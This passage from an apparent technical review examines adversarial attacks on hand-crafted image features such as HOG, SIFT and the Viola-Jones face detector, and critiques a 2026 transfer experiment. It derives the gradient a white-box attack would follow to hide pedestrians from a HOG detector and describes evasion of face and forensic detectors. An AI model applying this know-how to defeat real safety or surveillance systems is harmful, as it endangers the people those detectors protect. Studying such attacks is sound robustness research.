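A pixel with differences of 30 and 40 has an edge strength of 50 and a direction of about 53 degrees. The 60-degree filter gives 49.6 and the 40-degree filter gives 48.7.

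The next layer, called gating, decides how much of the edge strength ‖g‖ goes into each bin. The DPM's version of HOG uses hard bins, so a pixel gives its whole strength to bin k if

Gₖ > ‖g‖ · cos(π/K),

and nothing otherwise. With 18 directions, this means that the edge lies within 10 degrees of the bin's centre. The threshold in the example is 50 × cos 10° = 49.2, so the bin at 60 degrees gets all 50 points. Dense SIFT uses soft bins:

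hₖ = ‖g‖ · max(0, 1 − K · angleₖ / 360°),

where angleₖ is the angle between the edge and direction k. With soft bins and K = 18, the same pixel gives 32.8 points to the bin at 60 degrees and 17.2 to the bin at 40.

The remaining steps were easier to build. An ordinary filter layer can add up the pixels in each cell and group the cells into blocks, since both are weighted sums. Dividing a block by its length is a special case of a normalisation layer that networks of the time already had. The DPM's version then averages the normalised copies of each cell instead of listing them all. Finally, a clamping step caps every value at 0.2.

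Apart from omitting four texture values per cell, Mahendran and Vedaldi's networks gave practically the same output as the VLFeat programs. The gating needed a non-standard layer. They also had to modify the normalisation layer, because the DPM computes a block's length from the undirected edge strengths alone but divides all of the block's values by it. Soft binning is close to max(0, Gₖ − a‖g‖), with a = cos(2π/K), which is a common network operation except for the a‖g‖ term, which depends on edge strength.

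Their inversion errors indicate how well the gradient can steer a picture towards a chosen descriptor. The errors were 28.1% with hard bins and 10.7% with soft bins, against 66.2% for HOGgles. Gradient descent took about 60 seconds per picture, compared with two or three for HOGgles. Part of the remaining error may be due to the penalty that kept the pictures smooth, which an attacker could leave out.

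### What hard bins do to the gradient

Hard bins have a gradient almost everywhere, but it can be badly misleading. Suppose an attacker reduces the vertical difference in the example from 40 to 35. The edge turns from 53.1 to 49.4 degrees and crosses the bin border at 50 degrees. The table compares the resulting histogram entries with those that the gradient predicts.

| Type of bins | Before (40° / 60°) | Predicted by the gradient | Actual result |
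|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0 / 50 | 0 / 46 | 46.1 / 0 |
| Soft | 17.2 / 32.8 | 24.4 / 21.6 | 24.4 / 21.7 |

With hard bins, the gradient correctly predicts that the edge will weaken slightly, but not that it will move to another bin. The prediction is almost exact with soft bins.

Turning an edge is more useful to an attacker than strengthening it, but a gradient attack on hard bins would find only the changes that strengthen or weaken edges. A sideways difference of one grey level turns an edge of strength s by 1/s radians, or 57.3/s degrees. With soft bins 20 degrees apart, this moves 57.3/20, or about 2.9, points from one bin to the next, whatever the strength of the edge. Strengthening the edge by one grey level adds only one point in total.

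If such an attack failed on a DPM, that would be poor evidence that the detector was robust, because the attacker could compute the gradient on a copy of the detector with soft bins and try the altered picture on the real one. The pedestrian detector of 2005 already has soft bins, so an attacker would not need this workaround.

### Differentiating HOG piece by piece

Chiu and Fritz wrote each step of HOG as a formula with a derivative almost everywhere and used Chumpy, a program that applies the chain rule automatically. This let them compute the gradient without turning HOG into a network. They called the result ∇HOG, after the symbol for a gradient.

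The histogram was the awkward part, because it does not record which pixel contributed what. Chiu and Fritz replaced it with a separate map of the whole image for each direction bin. For bin b, centred on the direction μ_b, a pixel with edge direction θ has the value

F_b = ‖g‖ · max(0, 1 − |θ − μ_b| · B/180),

where B is the number of bins, normally 9. They then blurred each map with a filter that is twice as wide and high as a cell and weights pixels less the further they are from its centre. The values of the blurred maps at the cell centres are the same as the entries of the original histograms. Chiu and Fritz could have added the overlapping blocks too, but left them out because of the extra computation and because many of the applications that interested them did not use blocks.

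Chiu and Fritz attributed the failure of the gradient search by Vondrick and colleagues to the amount of computation needed to estimate the gradient numerically, by changing each pixel slightly and recomputing the descriptor. A pedestrian window has 8,192 pixels, so every step of the search would require thousands of HOG computations.

The inversion methods were compared on 101 pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, rebuilt from the DPM's version of HOG. The correlation between the rebuilt pictures and the originals was 0.76 for ∇HOG, 0.63 for the network version of HOG and 0.41 for HOGgles. With the original HOG, ∇HOG reached only 0.17, probably because the original gives a picture and its negative the same descriptor, which leaves the search with no information about which areas should be light and which dark.

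In another experiment, closer to what an attacker needs, Chiu and Fritz estimated the viewing angle of chairs in photographs by matching them with 3D models. Their program rendered a model and scored the match by the dot product of HOG descriptors from the same parts of the rendering and the photograph. It then used the gradient of this score, computed through HOG and the renderer, to adjust the model's angle and distance. On 247 chairs, the program chose the right one of four viewing directions 58.9% of the time, up from 47.3% for the previous method. With 24 directions, accuracy rose only from 15.2% to 16.9%.

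A dot product with a fixed descriptor has the same form as a linear SVM's score, so the experiment shows that HOG's gradient can be used to raise such a score. However, the experiment adjusted a few pose parameters rather than thousands of separate pixels.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, adjusted pixels to maximise a weighted sum of a representation's values. One version of their method starts from an existing picture and exaggerates the patterns in it. They used this maximisation to visualise neural networks, while their experiments on HOG and SIFT were inversions. If the weights came from a pedestrian detector, maximising the sum would raise the picture's pedestrian score. An attacker would replace their penalties for unnatural images with a limit on the change to the original.

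### From the SVM score to the pixels

The gradients from these papers are enough to construct a white-box attack on a HOG detector, although neither group carried one out. HOG turns the pixels x into brightness differences g, then direction maps h, cell histograms c and the normalised descriptor φ, and the SVM computes the score w·φ + b. By the chain rule, the response of the score to the pixels is

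v = (∂g/∂x)ᵀ (∂h/∂g)ᵀ (∂c/∂h)ᵀ (∂φ/∂c)ᵀ w.

Each bracket contains the derivatives of one step, and the raised T means the calculation runs backwards through that step. For the pedestrian window, the calculation starts with the 3,780 weights and converts them into one sensitivity for each of the 1,152 histogram entries. It then computes nine sensitivities per pixel (one for each direction bin), then two (for the horizontal and vertical differences), and finally one.

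The normalisation step deals with the descriptors that no picture has. Suppose a block's 36 histogram entries form the list c, with length ‖c‖, and its normalised list is u = c/‖c‖. If w_B is the list of the SVM's weights for this block, the score's sensitivity to the histogram entries is

(w_B − (w_B·u) u) / ‖c‖,

ignoring the small constant in the normalisation. The subtraction removes the part of the weights that would only change the block's contrast, because normalisation would cancel such a change. Dividing by ‖c‖ makes the score more sensitive in faint blocks, which is why faint stripes have such a large effect on a plain patch. A cell that belongs to four blocks gets the sum of four such terms, so conflicting demands from different blocks partly cancel.

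The last step combines the effects of a pixel on its neighbours. If a and b are the score's sensitivities to the horizontal and vertical differences at each position, the sensitivity to a given pixel is

v = a(left) − a(right) + b(above) − b(below),

where the words in brackets refer to the neighbouring pixels. To hide a pedestrian, the attacker would run PGD, moving each pixel against the sign of its v at every step.

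A flat area has no edge direction, so the gradient is undefined there and the attack may need a random first step. In versions of HOG that cap values at 0.2, small changes to a value above the cap do not affect the score. In a DPM, the best part positions may change after each step, so the program has to find them again. To hide a person, the attack must lower the score of every overlapping window, at every image size, where the detector would find them, whereas a false alarm requires only one high-scoring window.

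### Pixel attacks on forensic features

Researchers in image forensics have carried out similar attacks on SVMs that use other hand-crafted features. Their detectors are used to tell whether someone has processed a picture, for example with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of those around it. Many use SPAM features, which are statistics of the differences between neighbouring pixels.

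*Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection* (2018) reports an attack that alters the pixels of processed images to make them pass as unprocessed. The attack changed 20% of the pixels in each round instead of using plain gradient descent, which was unsuitable because the features are complicated and pixels must be whole numbers. *Improving the security of Image Manipulation Detection through One-and-a-half-class Multiple Classification* (2019) describes an attack of this kind as following an approximate gradient of the SVM's output with respect to the pixels. It can therefore work even when the features can't be inverted.

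The attack in the 2018 paper succeeded every time against every detector. When it only had to cross the decision boundary, the average PSNR was between 54.5 and 56.8 dB, depending on the detector. That is equivalent to changing between 14% and 23% of the pixels by a single grey level, far too little for a person to see. Lowering the SVM's estimated probability that the image had been processed to 0.1 instead of 0.5 reduced the PSNR to between 52.0 and 54.2 dB. An attacker might accept this extra distortion because an image further from the boundary is more likely to also mislead a slightly different detector.

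These results show that a complicated hand-crafted feature does not protect an SVM from an attack on the pixels. They are weaker evidence about how small a change would mislead a pedestrian detector, because forensic features are designed to detect traces that people cannot see. Invisible changes can be expected to affect such features, whereas a person's outline usually produces much stronger edges.

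### The Viola-Jones face detector

Viola-Jones, published in 2001, was long the standard method for finding faces in photographs. It compares the average brightness of neighbouring rectangles, which can pick up, for instance, that the eyes are usually darker than the cheeks. People designed these comparisons, but training selects which ones to use. Each comparison adds one of two values to a total, depending on whether the difference in brightness exceeds a threshold. A window counts as a face only if its total is high enough at each of a series of stages. Small changes to the pixels usually don't move any difference across its threshold, so the totals stay the same and their gradient is zero almost everywhere.

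In 2016, researchers who had fooled face-recognition networks with printed eyeglass frames found a way around this. They replaced each sudden jump with a smooth S-shaped curve, so that the contribution of a comparison became

low + (high − low) · sigmoid(k(f − t)),

where f is the brightness difference, t is its threshold and k controls how steep the curve is. They could then use gradient descent to lower the total while penalising large changes to the picture. They attacked only the first stage, because failing one stage is enough for the detector to reject a window.

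The researchers tested this white-box attack on 20 frontal photographs of faces and changed only pixels on the face. The detector missed 19 of the 20 altered faces. The average change per pixel, counting all three colour channels together, was about 16 grey levels, which the researchers considered noticeable. When they first added accessories such as glasses, a blond wig or a winter hat, the attack worked on all 20 with an average further change of about 3 levels. That figure excludes the accessories, which are plainly visible. The researchers tested only digitally edited images, not photographs of people wearing the accessories.

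McCoyd and Wagner (2016), in *Spoofing 2D Face Detection*, tried to do the opposite and make Viola-Jones detect a face where people would not notice one. They treated the detector as a black box whose only output was whether it had found a face. They started with a photograph of a face and tried to turn it into a harmless cover image, such as a picture of granite, without losing the detection.

Simple blending failed because Viola-Jones stopped detecting the face when the blend contained more than 16% granite, while McCoyd and Wagner could still see it until the proportion reached 58%. Replacing random pixels with granite also failed, although Viola-Jones still detected the face in some images with up to 29% of the pixels replaced.

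They then changed one random pixel at a time, moving its value halfway towards that of the same pixel in the cover image and undoing the change if the detector no longer found a face. With granite, sand and plain white covers, this produced images that Viola-Jones still accepted but that did not look like faces to the two researchers. When they displayed the images on a tablet and photographed them with a webcam, the detector no longer found a face.

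To make the attack work through a camera, the researchers simulated the camera's blur, noise and changes in brightness and contrast. They kept a pixel change only if the detector found the face in all ten simulated captures. With a white cover, the detector found a face in 97% of real captures of one image, which they described as resembling abstract art, and in 70% of captures of a later image from the same run. Two earlier images from that run had passed every simulated test but only 18% and 9% of the real ones, so the simulation predicted real results only roughly. With a granite cover, the attack failed because the detector stopped finding the face while people could still see it.

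McCoyd and Wagner had also tried to estimate a gradient by measuring how far they could change each small region before the detector no longer found the face. They then changed the least sensitive regions most. This left the main facial features in place and easy for people to recognise.

McCoyd and Wagner's successful images are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because the pixels changed a great deal from the original face and the researchers wanted people to see something different. The images are closer to deliberately constructed false alarms. The researchers showed only a few and judged for themselves whether the faces were noticeable, so the experiment demonstrates that such images exist but gives no general success rate.

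### Direct attacks on HOG classifiers

Published attacks computed directly against HOG classifiers are much harder to find. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on HOG under attack before testing image changes made to fool a neural network. The most relevant study it covers is by Mohammed and colleagues (2025), who tested nine machine-learning models that used HOG features to detect orthopaedic diseases.

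Mohammed and colleagues used FGSM, its multi-step version (the basic iterative method), label poisoning and model extraction. Label poisoning corrupts the training data and model extraction tries to copy the classifier, so neither misleads a finished classifier by altering an image. Hsain and colleagues report that the classifiers were substantially vulnerable, but give no success rates or sizes for the changes. They also do not specify whether FGSM altered the medical images or only their HOG descriptors. If it altered only the descriptors, the results may not correspond to any image, and the attack's success would be weak evidence of what someone could achieve by editing a scan.

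The other studies in the review test HOG less directly. James and colleagues (2019) described "evasion attacks" against an SVM with HOG features, but they used ordinary changes such as blur and rotation, not ones calculated to mislead the classifier. Hayes and Danezis (2017) attacked SVMs and other classical models using only the models' output scores, but these models worked on raw pixels. Lal and colleagues (2021) attacked a system for diagnosing diabetic eye disease that combined HOG with other hand-crafted features and a deep network. The system reached 99.9% accuracy under attack, but they had trained it on altered images, so HOG may have contributed little to its resistance.

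The review lists no attack on a pedestrian detector. Direct pixel attacks on the standard combination of HOG and a linear SVM are therefore scarce, if they exist at all, even though researchers have been able to compute the necessary gradient since 2014. The experiments on forensic SVMs and Viola-Jones make it likely that such an attack would work, but they do not show whether it would need to change pixels by one grey level or by twenty.

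## Perturbations made for a neural network and tested on HOG classifiers

Testing a transfer attack is much simpler than attacking a HOG detector directly, which requires a gradient through HOG. Researchers can alter photographs to mislead a neural network, compute HOG on the altered photographs and count how many a HOG classifier still gets right. Hsain and colleagues did this in January 2026 and concluded that hand-crafted features offer no protection. Their classifiers lost a lot of accuracy, but it is unclear how much of that loss any disturbance of the same size would have caused.

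### The 2026 experiment

The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Hsain and colleagues enlarged them to 64 by 64 and computed the attacks on VGG16, a deep network that classified 89% of its test pictures correctly. They used FGSM and a ten-step version of PGD, with budgets of 4/255 and 8/255.

They then converted the pictures to greyscale, computed their HOG descriptors, and trained five classifiers on the descriptors of the unaltered pictures. One was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a picture the most common label among the three training pictures with the most similar descriptors. The others were a linear SVM, a nonlinear kernel SVM, a small neural network, and a decision tree, which applies a series of thresholds to individual HOG values. For comparison, they also tested the altered pictures on AlexNet,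 a deep network that works directly on pixels.

The basic version of HOG used cells of 8 by 8 pixels and six direction bins, and normalised each cell separately. Six other versions changed the cell size, the number of bins or the block size, and an eighth setting repeated the basic version with the larger budget. None used the standard pedestrian detector's combination of nine bins and blocks of 2 by 2 cells.

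FGSM with a budget of 4/255 reduced the accuracy of the HOG classifiers by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.77, a relative drop of 14.4%. The table gives results for the basic version of HOG, and guessing would score 0.1. The first column comes from cross-validation, in which each classifier is tested on pictures left out of its training.

| Classifier | Unaltered, left out of training | Unaltered, used in training | PGD, 4/255 | FGSM, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 | FGSM, 8/255 |
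|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.269 | 0.543 | 0.370 | 0.304 | 0.259 | 0.139 |
| Decision tree | 0.234 | 0.352 | 0.234 | 0.208 | 0.200 | 0.149 |
| Linear SVM | 0.413 | 0.420 | 0.325 | 0.274 | 0.272 | 0.177 |
| Kernel SVM | 0.334 | 0.743 | 0.432 | 0.310 | 0.258 | 0.132 |
| Small neural network | not reported | 0.485 | 0.349 | 0.280 | 0.288 | 0.178 |

FGSM did more harm than PGD in all 32 combinations of a classical classifier and a HOG setting, and in all eight tests of the small network. Larger HOG blocks reduced the accuracy loss for most classifiers. The kernel SVM lost 58% of its accuracy when HOG normalised single cells, 44% with blocks of 2 by 2 cells and 31% with blocks of 3 by 3. The decision tree's loss rose from 41% to 51%. Hsain and colleagues left the tree out of their final comparison with AlexNet, for which they used the largest blocks.

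They also concluded that doubling the budget does disproportionate damage. Their figures suggest the opposite, because the first 4 grey levels reduced every classifier's accuracy more than the next 4 did. The kernel SVM lost 43 percentage points and then another 18.

### Scores on familiar pictures

The attacks altered the training pictures, so each classifier was scored on altered versions of pictures it had learned from. Hsain and colleagues considered this acceptable because they wanted to measure the relative loss, not how well the classifiers handle new pictures. They do not discuss how it might distort the loss itself, but comparing the figures in their tables suggests that the distortion is large.

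The problem is clearest with the nearest-neighbour classifier. The closest match to an unaltered training picture is the picture itself, so one of the three votes is always correct. This helps explain why the classifier scored 0.543 on these pictures but only 0.269 in cross-validation. After FGSM at 4/255 it scored 0.304, still higher than its score on unaltered pictures outside its training set. Much of the fall from 0.543 may therefore come from losing the guaranteed correct vote.

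The same applies to the kernel SVM, whose fall from 0.743 to 0.310 is the most striking result for the basic version of HOG. Its cross-validation score was 0.334, so it did only slightly worse under attack than on unfamiliar pictures. But memorisation cannot explain why all four classical classifiers scored far below their cross-validation results at 8/255.

The linear SVM provides the best evidence that the perturbations do real damage, because it had hardly memorised its training images. Its accuracy was 0.420 on those images and 0.413 on new ones. It lost about a third of its accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255 and more than half at 8/255. It is also the classifier most like those in the old HOG detectors.

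Memorisation may also explain part of the benefit of larger blocks. They lengthen the descriptor from 384 numbers to 1,944, which may make an altered picture more likely to remain closest to its own original. The linear SVM's loss fell from 35% to 27%, a smaller improvement than the kernel SVM's. Hsain and colleagues suggest that larger blocks smooth out the attack. Larger blocks may also help because a faint cell stays weak next to cells with strong edges, whereas normalising each cell separately brings even the faintest cell up to full strength.

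Hsain and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one dataset, computed the attacks with only one network, and did not repeat the training. However, they did train the small neural network on the same unaltered descriptors once for each budget, and it scored 0.485 the first time and 0.420 the second. Differences of a few points between HOG settings therefore mean little, at least for that network.

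### Chosen changes or plain noise

The experiment had no random-noise control, so it can't distinguish a transferred attack from general sensitivity to fine disturbances. HOG could well have this sensitivity, since its normalisation strengthens weak edges. If every pixel moves up or down by 4 grey levels at random, the difference between a pixel's two neighbours changes by 8, 0 or -8, with a typical size of 5.7. The measured direction of a weak edge with a brightness difference of 10 would typically turn by about 30 degrees, which is the full width of an orientation bin when there are six.

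Enlarging the images probably made this worse. HOG compares pixels that are two apart, and in an image of twice the size these are only one original pixel apart, so gradual edges become about half as strong. The perturbation was added after the enlargement, so it kept its full strength.

A suitable control would change each pixel by the same amount as FGSM but in a random direction. The result is hard to predict, because a similar control that Liu and colleagues ran on GIST and CEDD gave opposite results for the two descriptors. If random noise did as much damage as FGSM, Hsain and colleagues would still have shown that these classifiers are fragile, but not that they share a weakness with VGG16.

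The difference between FGSM and PGD also fits the noise explanation. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD exploits details specific to VGG16 that do not survive HOG, while FGSM damages the edges that HOG records. A simpler possibility is that FGSM changes the picture more. In *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (2021), Chen, Tao and colleagues found that when each pixel could change by up to 16 grey levels, PGD typically changed pixels by about 7, while FGSM changed nearly every pixel by the full 16. When they held the typical change at 15 levels for seven iterative attacks, almost all of them transferred about equally well to other networks. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), which tested image-recognition platforms including Baidu's, likewise found that success depended on the total change and not on the largest change to any pixel.

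Hsain and colleagues present FGSM's advantage as a reversal of the usual order. PGD is the stronger attack on the network for which it is computed, and it reduced VGG16's accuracy to about 0.01, compared with 0.18 for FGSM. But Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had already found in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) that single-step attacks transfer somewhat better between networks than multi-step ones. The pattern is also not specific to HOG, since AlexNet's accuracy in the 2026 experiment was lower after FGSM (0.77) than after PGD (0.83).

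Comparing results at the two budgets gives a rough check of the simpler explanation, that total change matters most. If PGD uses about half of its budget on average, PGD at 8/255 should do about as much damage as FGSM at 4/255. The linear SVM scored 0.272 and 0.274 in these two tests, the decision tree 0.200 and 0.208, and the small network 0.288 and 0.280. PGD did somewhat more harm to the other two classifiers. These results fit the explanation fairly well, but Hsain and colleagues do not report the total change for either attack, and their PGD may have used more of its budget than Chen's did.

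The paper's one related measurement is hard to reconcile with the stated budget. To show that the changes were hard to see, the paper reports the cosine similarity between original and altered pictures, which equals 1 when one picture is an exact multiple of the other. At 8/255 the average was 0.831 for FGSM and 0.832 for PGD. At face value, these figures suggest that both attacks changed the pictures by about the same amount, which would count against the simpler explanation. However, changing every pixel of a moderately bright picture by 8 levels should give a similarity above 0.99, and a value of 0.83 would need a typical change of at least 70 levels. Either the figures describe something other than ordinary pixel values, or the changes were much larger than stated.

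### Transfer among classical classifiers

The evidence that attacks transfer between classical classifiers is much clearer when the classifiers take the same pixels as input. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained a deep network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier on the MNIST digits. They computed an attack for each and tested the altered digits on all the others. For most attacks they used FGSM with a budget of 0.25, 16 times the smaller budget in the HOG experiment.

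Digits altered to mislead logistic regression also misled the linear SVM 91% of the time and the decision tree 87% of the time. The deep network was the hardest to mislead, misclassifying at most 38% of any set of altered digits, and the nearest-neighbour classifier was also fairly resistant. Digits altered to mislead the decision tree misled the network less often than the other sets did, but they were also changed far less, so the results are not directly comparable.

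Papernot and colleagues also trained five copies of each classifier on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Each copy of logistic regression misclassified more than 94% of the digits altered to fool any other copy. One would expect this if linear classifiers trained for the same task end up with similar weights, because the change that most harms one is then nearly the most harmful to the others.

They used this similarity to attack a commercial service without knowing how it worked. They trained a digit classifier on Amazon's machine-learning platform, sent it 800 queries, and trained their own logistic regression on the labels it returned. They then altered digits so that their own model would mislabel them, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, and Amazon's classifier mislabeled 96% of them. They later found in the documentation that Amazon also used logistic regression. With the same method,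 a classifier on Google's platform mislabeled 89% of the altered digits. Google had not disclosed what type of classifier it used.

These results make it plausible that an attack could transfer from one HOG classifier to another, since both would receive the same descriptor. They provide much less evidence about transfer from VGG16 to a HOG classifier, because HOG replaces the pixels with different inputs. Pixel changes that align with one classifier's weights may not align with the HOG classifier's weights after HOG has sorted the edges into bins.

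### Claims that HOG and SIFT protect against attack

Several groups have argued, contrary to Hsain and colleagues, that adding hand-crafted features makes a system more resistant. In *Lateralization in Agents' Decision Making* (Siddique, Browne and Grimshaw, 2023), a system for telling cats from dogs first uses five deep networks to classify the whole picture, the face and parts such as the eyes and nose. If the classifications of the parts and the whole differ, a second stage uses HOG and SIFT features with rule-based classifiers, and the system combines the results of both stages.

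Under a strong FGSM attack, this system was 81.1% accurate, compared with 70.4% for a VGG network. Hsain and colleagues cite this comparison, but ResNet, the best network in the same test, reached 77.6%, only about 3.5 percentage points below this system.

The same group extended the design to 200 bird species in *Lateralized Learning for Multi-Class Visual Classification Tasks* (Siddique, Browne and Grimshaw, 2023), feeding HOG and SIFT features to a set of random forests (collections of decision trees). The system was more accurate than four ordinary networks under every attack, but it was also more accurate on unaltered pictures, classifying 76.4% correctly compared with 57.4% for the best network. Under the milder of two iterative attacks, the system lost 19.9% of its original accuracy, while VGG lost 16.2% and AlexNet 18.1%. Under the other three attacks, it lost a smaller share than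 any of the networks, though sometimes only slightly.

Neither study shows that HOG or SIFT was responsible for the resistance. Both report results only for the whole system, which included several deep networks and was trained on images with labelled parts. In the bird study, the researchers computed the attacks on a ResNet50 network, so the attacks did not target the hand-crafted features. Siddique and colleagues attribute the resistance to the way the system combines parts and wholes.

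The more recent defence by He and colleagues links each SIFT keypoint to its five nearest neighbours, processes the resulting graph with a neural network, and combines the output with that of an ordinary image network. They report better resistance to PGD on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets, with only a small loss of accuracy on unaltered images. They describe the attacks as white-box, but a complete white-box attack would have to account for how pixel changes move keypoints and alter their descriptors. They describe gradients flowing back through the two networks during training, but not through SIFT. If the attacks also computed no gradients through SIFT, they left part of the system untested.

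Their argument for SIFT's stability is also weak. They illustrate it with random noise and note that a descriptor moves a much shorter distance than the picture does. These distances can't be compared directly, because SIFT scales its descriptors to a fixed length, which limits how far apart any two can be, while the distance between two pictures grows with the number of pixels.

A hand-crafted feature can help against attacks that don't target it but fail against one that does. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (2026) added hand-designed statistics of an image's frequencies to an existing detector of AI-generated images. On one benchmark of attacked images, this raised average precision from 0.857 to 0.873. The researchers then designed an attack that made these statistics in fake images resemble those in real ones, and the share of fakes that the improved detector caught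 fell by about 30%.

### What a fair comparison would need

Comparing HOG with learned features is difficult because their accuracy differs so much before any attack, and the ranking can depend on whether losses are measured in percentage points or as a share of original accuracy. With the largest blocks, the accuracy of the linear SVM in the 2026 experiment fell from 0.497 to 0.361, and AlexNet's fell from 0.90 to 0.77. The SVM lost 27% of its original accuracy and AlexNet 14%, but in percentage points the losses were nearly equal, at 14 and 13. The nearest-neighbour classifier lost a larger share than AlexNet but fewer points.

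Total accuracy also reflects only the net effect of an attack. When a classifier is wrong about more than half of the images from the start, an attack may correct some mistakes while causing others. A better test uses images that all the systems initially classify correctly and finds the smallest change to each image that makes each system misclassify it.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) measured how large a change was needed to fool classifiers that work on raw pixels. Kernel machines, the family that includes the kernel SVM, score a picture by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training pictures. The researchers used 388 pictures of clothing that every classifier had identified correctly. For each picture and classifier, they ran a strong white-box attack with different budgets, or limits on the size of the change, to find the smallest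 budget that worked. One kernel machine needed a larger change for the median picture than networks trained to resist attacks. In wider tests, kernel machines were consistently more resistant than ordinarily trained networks, sometimes by 40 percentage points at the same budget.

These classifiers had no hand-crafted features, so the results do not show whether HOG helps or hurts. But they show that an older type of classifier need not be more fragile than a network, and that the choice of classifier can greatly affect robustness. A test of HOG should therefore use the same classifier, such as a linear SVM, on HOG and on features from a network. A task on which both do well, such as telling pedestrians from background, would be more informative than CIFAR-10, because a weak system is often right by only a narrow margin, even on pictures that both systems get right.

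The attacks would also have to suit each system. An attack on HOG would have to follow the gradient through the descriptor, with soft bins in place of the original hard ones. Yadav and colleagues also ran an attack that needs no gradient, to check that a misleading gradient was not making their classifiers look stronger than they were, and HOG needs the same check. Each system would also need the random-noise control.

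Transfer attacks would have to be tested in both directions, from networks to HOG classifiers and from HOG classifiers to networks. In the 2026 experiment, nearly all the HOG classifiers lost a larger share of their accuracy than AlexNet did, even though one would expect attacks made for VGG16 to transfer more easily to AlexNet, which was also a deep network trained on the pixels of the same pictures. This is a further reason to suspect that part of the HOG classifiers' loss came from sensitivity to noise.

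## Whether the early findings are the same phenomenon as adversarial examples in deep networks

Some of the early attacks exploit the same weakness as adversarial examples in deep networks, while others only look similar. The table compares them on how visible the change was, whether it was calculated to cause an error, what kind of system failed, how accurate that system was beforehand, and whether the attack also worked on other systems. A dash means that the question does not apply or that the answer is not in the studies.

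| Case | Visible change? | Calculated? | What failed | Accuracy beforehand | Worked on other systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filters, 2004–2005 | Yes, whole words | Yes | Linear classifier | Caught 80% of spam in one test | – |
| SIFT image search, 2009–2012 | Slight to obvious | Yes | Matching, no classifier | High for copies | – |
| Shared HOG descriptors, 2011 | Slight | Yes | No system tested | – | – |
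| HOG false alarms, 2013 | No change | No | DPM | Among the best of its time | – |
| Linear classifiers on digits, 2013–2014 | Faint to obvious | Yes | Linear classifier | 80–98% | Partly |
| Viola-Jones face detector, 2016 | Noticeable | Yes | Trained detector | – | – |
| Forensic SVMs, 2018 | No | Yes | SVM on hand-crafted features | – | – |
| HOG classifiers, 2026 | Small budget | Yes, for a network | Classifiers on HOG | 23–41% | Yes, but without a noise control |
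| Deep networks, 2013 | Hardly | Yes | Deep network | Over 98% on digits | Yes |

The spam filters and linear digit classifiers failed in the same way as deep networks. In each case, someone worked out which change would move a trained classifier's score furthest and used it to make the classifier give a wrong answer. The spam attacks differ mainly in that anyone could see the added words.

SIFT-based image search failed for another reason. Changing a few pixels can be enough to remove a keypoint or change its orientation, so the attack doesn't need thousands of tiny changes that add up.

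The HOG findings of 2011 and 2013 are not adversarial examples, because the 2011 finding involved no classifier and the 2013 finding involved no altered images.

Among hand-crafted features, the forensic SVMs come closest to the deep-network case because invisible changes to the pixels defeated a trained classifier, but that experiment dates from 2018. No case from before 2013 involves a barely visible change to an image that made an accurate trained classifier fail.

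### The dispute over who came first

Biggio and Roli wrote *Wild Patterns* partly to correct the belief that research on such attacks began in 2014. They traced it to work by Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and described the altered spam messages of that period as the first adversarial examples against linear spam filters. NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, held a workshop on the subject in 2007.

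The best argument that the two are the same phenomenon is that early researchers and deep-learning researchers were both trying to find an input that a classifier gets wrong while staying within certain limits. The limits depend on what the attacker wants. A spam message has to remain readable, a malicious PDF has to keep working, and a photograph may have to look unchanged. On this view, invisibility is just the limit that suits photographs. Biggio and Roli called it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally changed, because a real attacker would change the input as much as the limits allow to make the classifier confidently wrong. They also listed ideas that deep-learning researchers later rediscovered, including attacks computed on a substitute classifier and attacks that follow projected gradients.

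The citations support their complaint. Neither Szegedy and colleagues nor Goodfellow and colleagues cited any of the work on spam or malware. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, cited Dalvi and colleagues but treated their work as a different problem, in which attackers manipulate the learning system, for example by inserting malicious training data. That was a mistake, because the spammers in Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 study altered their messages to get past an already trained filter.

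The case for dating the discovery of adversarial examples to 2013 is that Szegedy and colleagues observed something no one had shown before. They were trying to find out what networks had learned and, as Biggio and Roli recount, expected to need visible changes to the object or its background to change a network's answer. Instead, the changes that altered AlexNet's answers on 64 photographs averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 grey levels. The work on spam had given no reason to expect that an accurate image classifier would fail on a change people could hardly see.

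The discovery of transfer was also partly new. Biggio and colleagues had shown in the same year that an attack computed on a copy of a classifier, trained on different files, also worked on the original. Szegedy and colleagues trained small networks on separate halves of a set of digits. Digits altered just enough to fool one network produced an error rate of only 5.9% in a network of the same design trained on the other half, compared with 2.4% for random noise. When they enlarged the changes to an average of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of the same size. It was still 22% when the two networks also had different numbers of units. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* treats transfer between different techniques, such as from an SVM to a deep network, as a separate category. Szegedy and colleagues also reported examples of this,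 between networks and linear classifiers.

Part of the dispute is about what "adversarial example" means. Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) pointed out in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* that the term first meant an image with an imperceptible change, and only later came to cover any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. The spam attacks of 2004 qualify under the later definition. Biggio and Roli are right that the weakness of linear classifiers and much of the method were already known. But the 2013 result was a new finding about accurate image classifiers that the earlier work had not predicted.

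### Simple classifiers on fixed features

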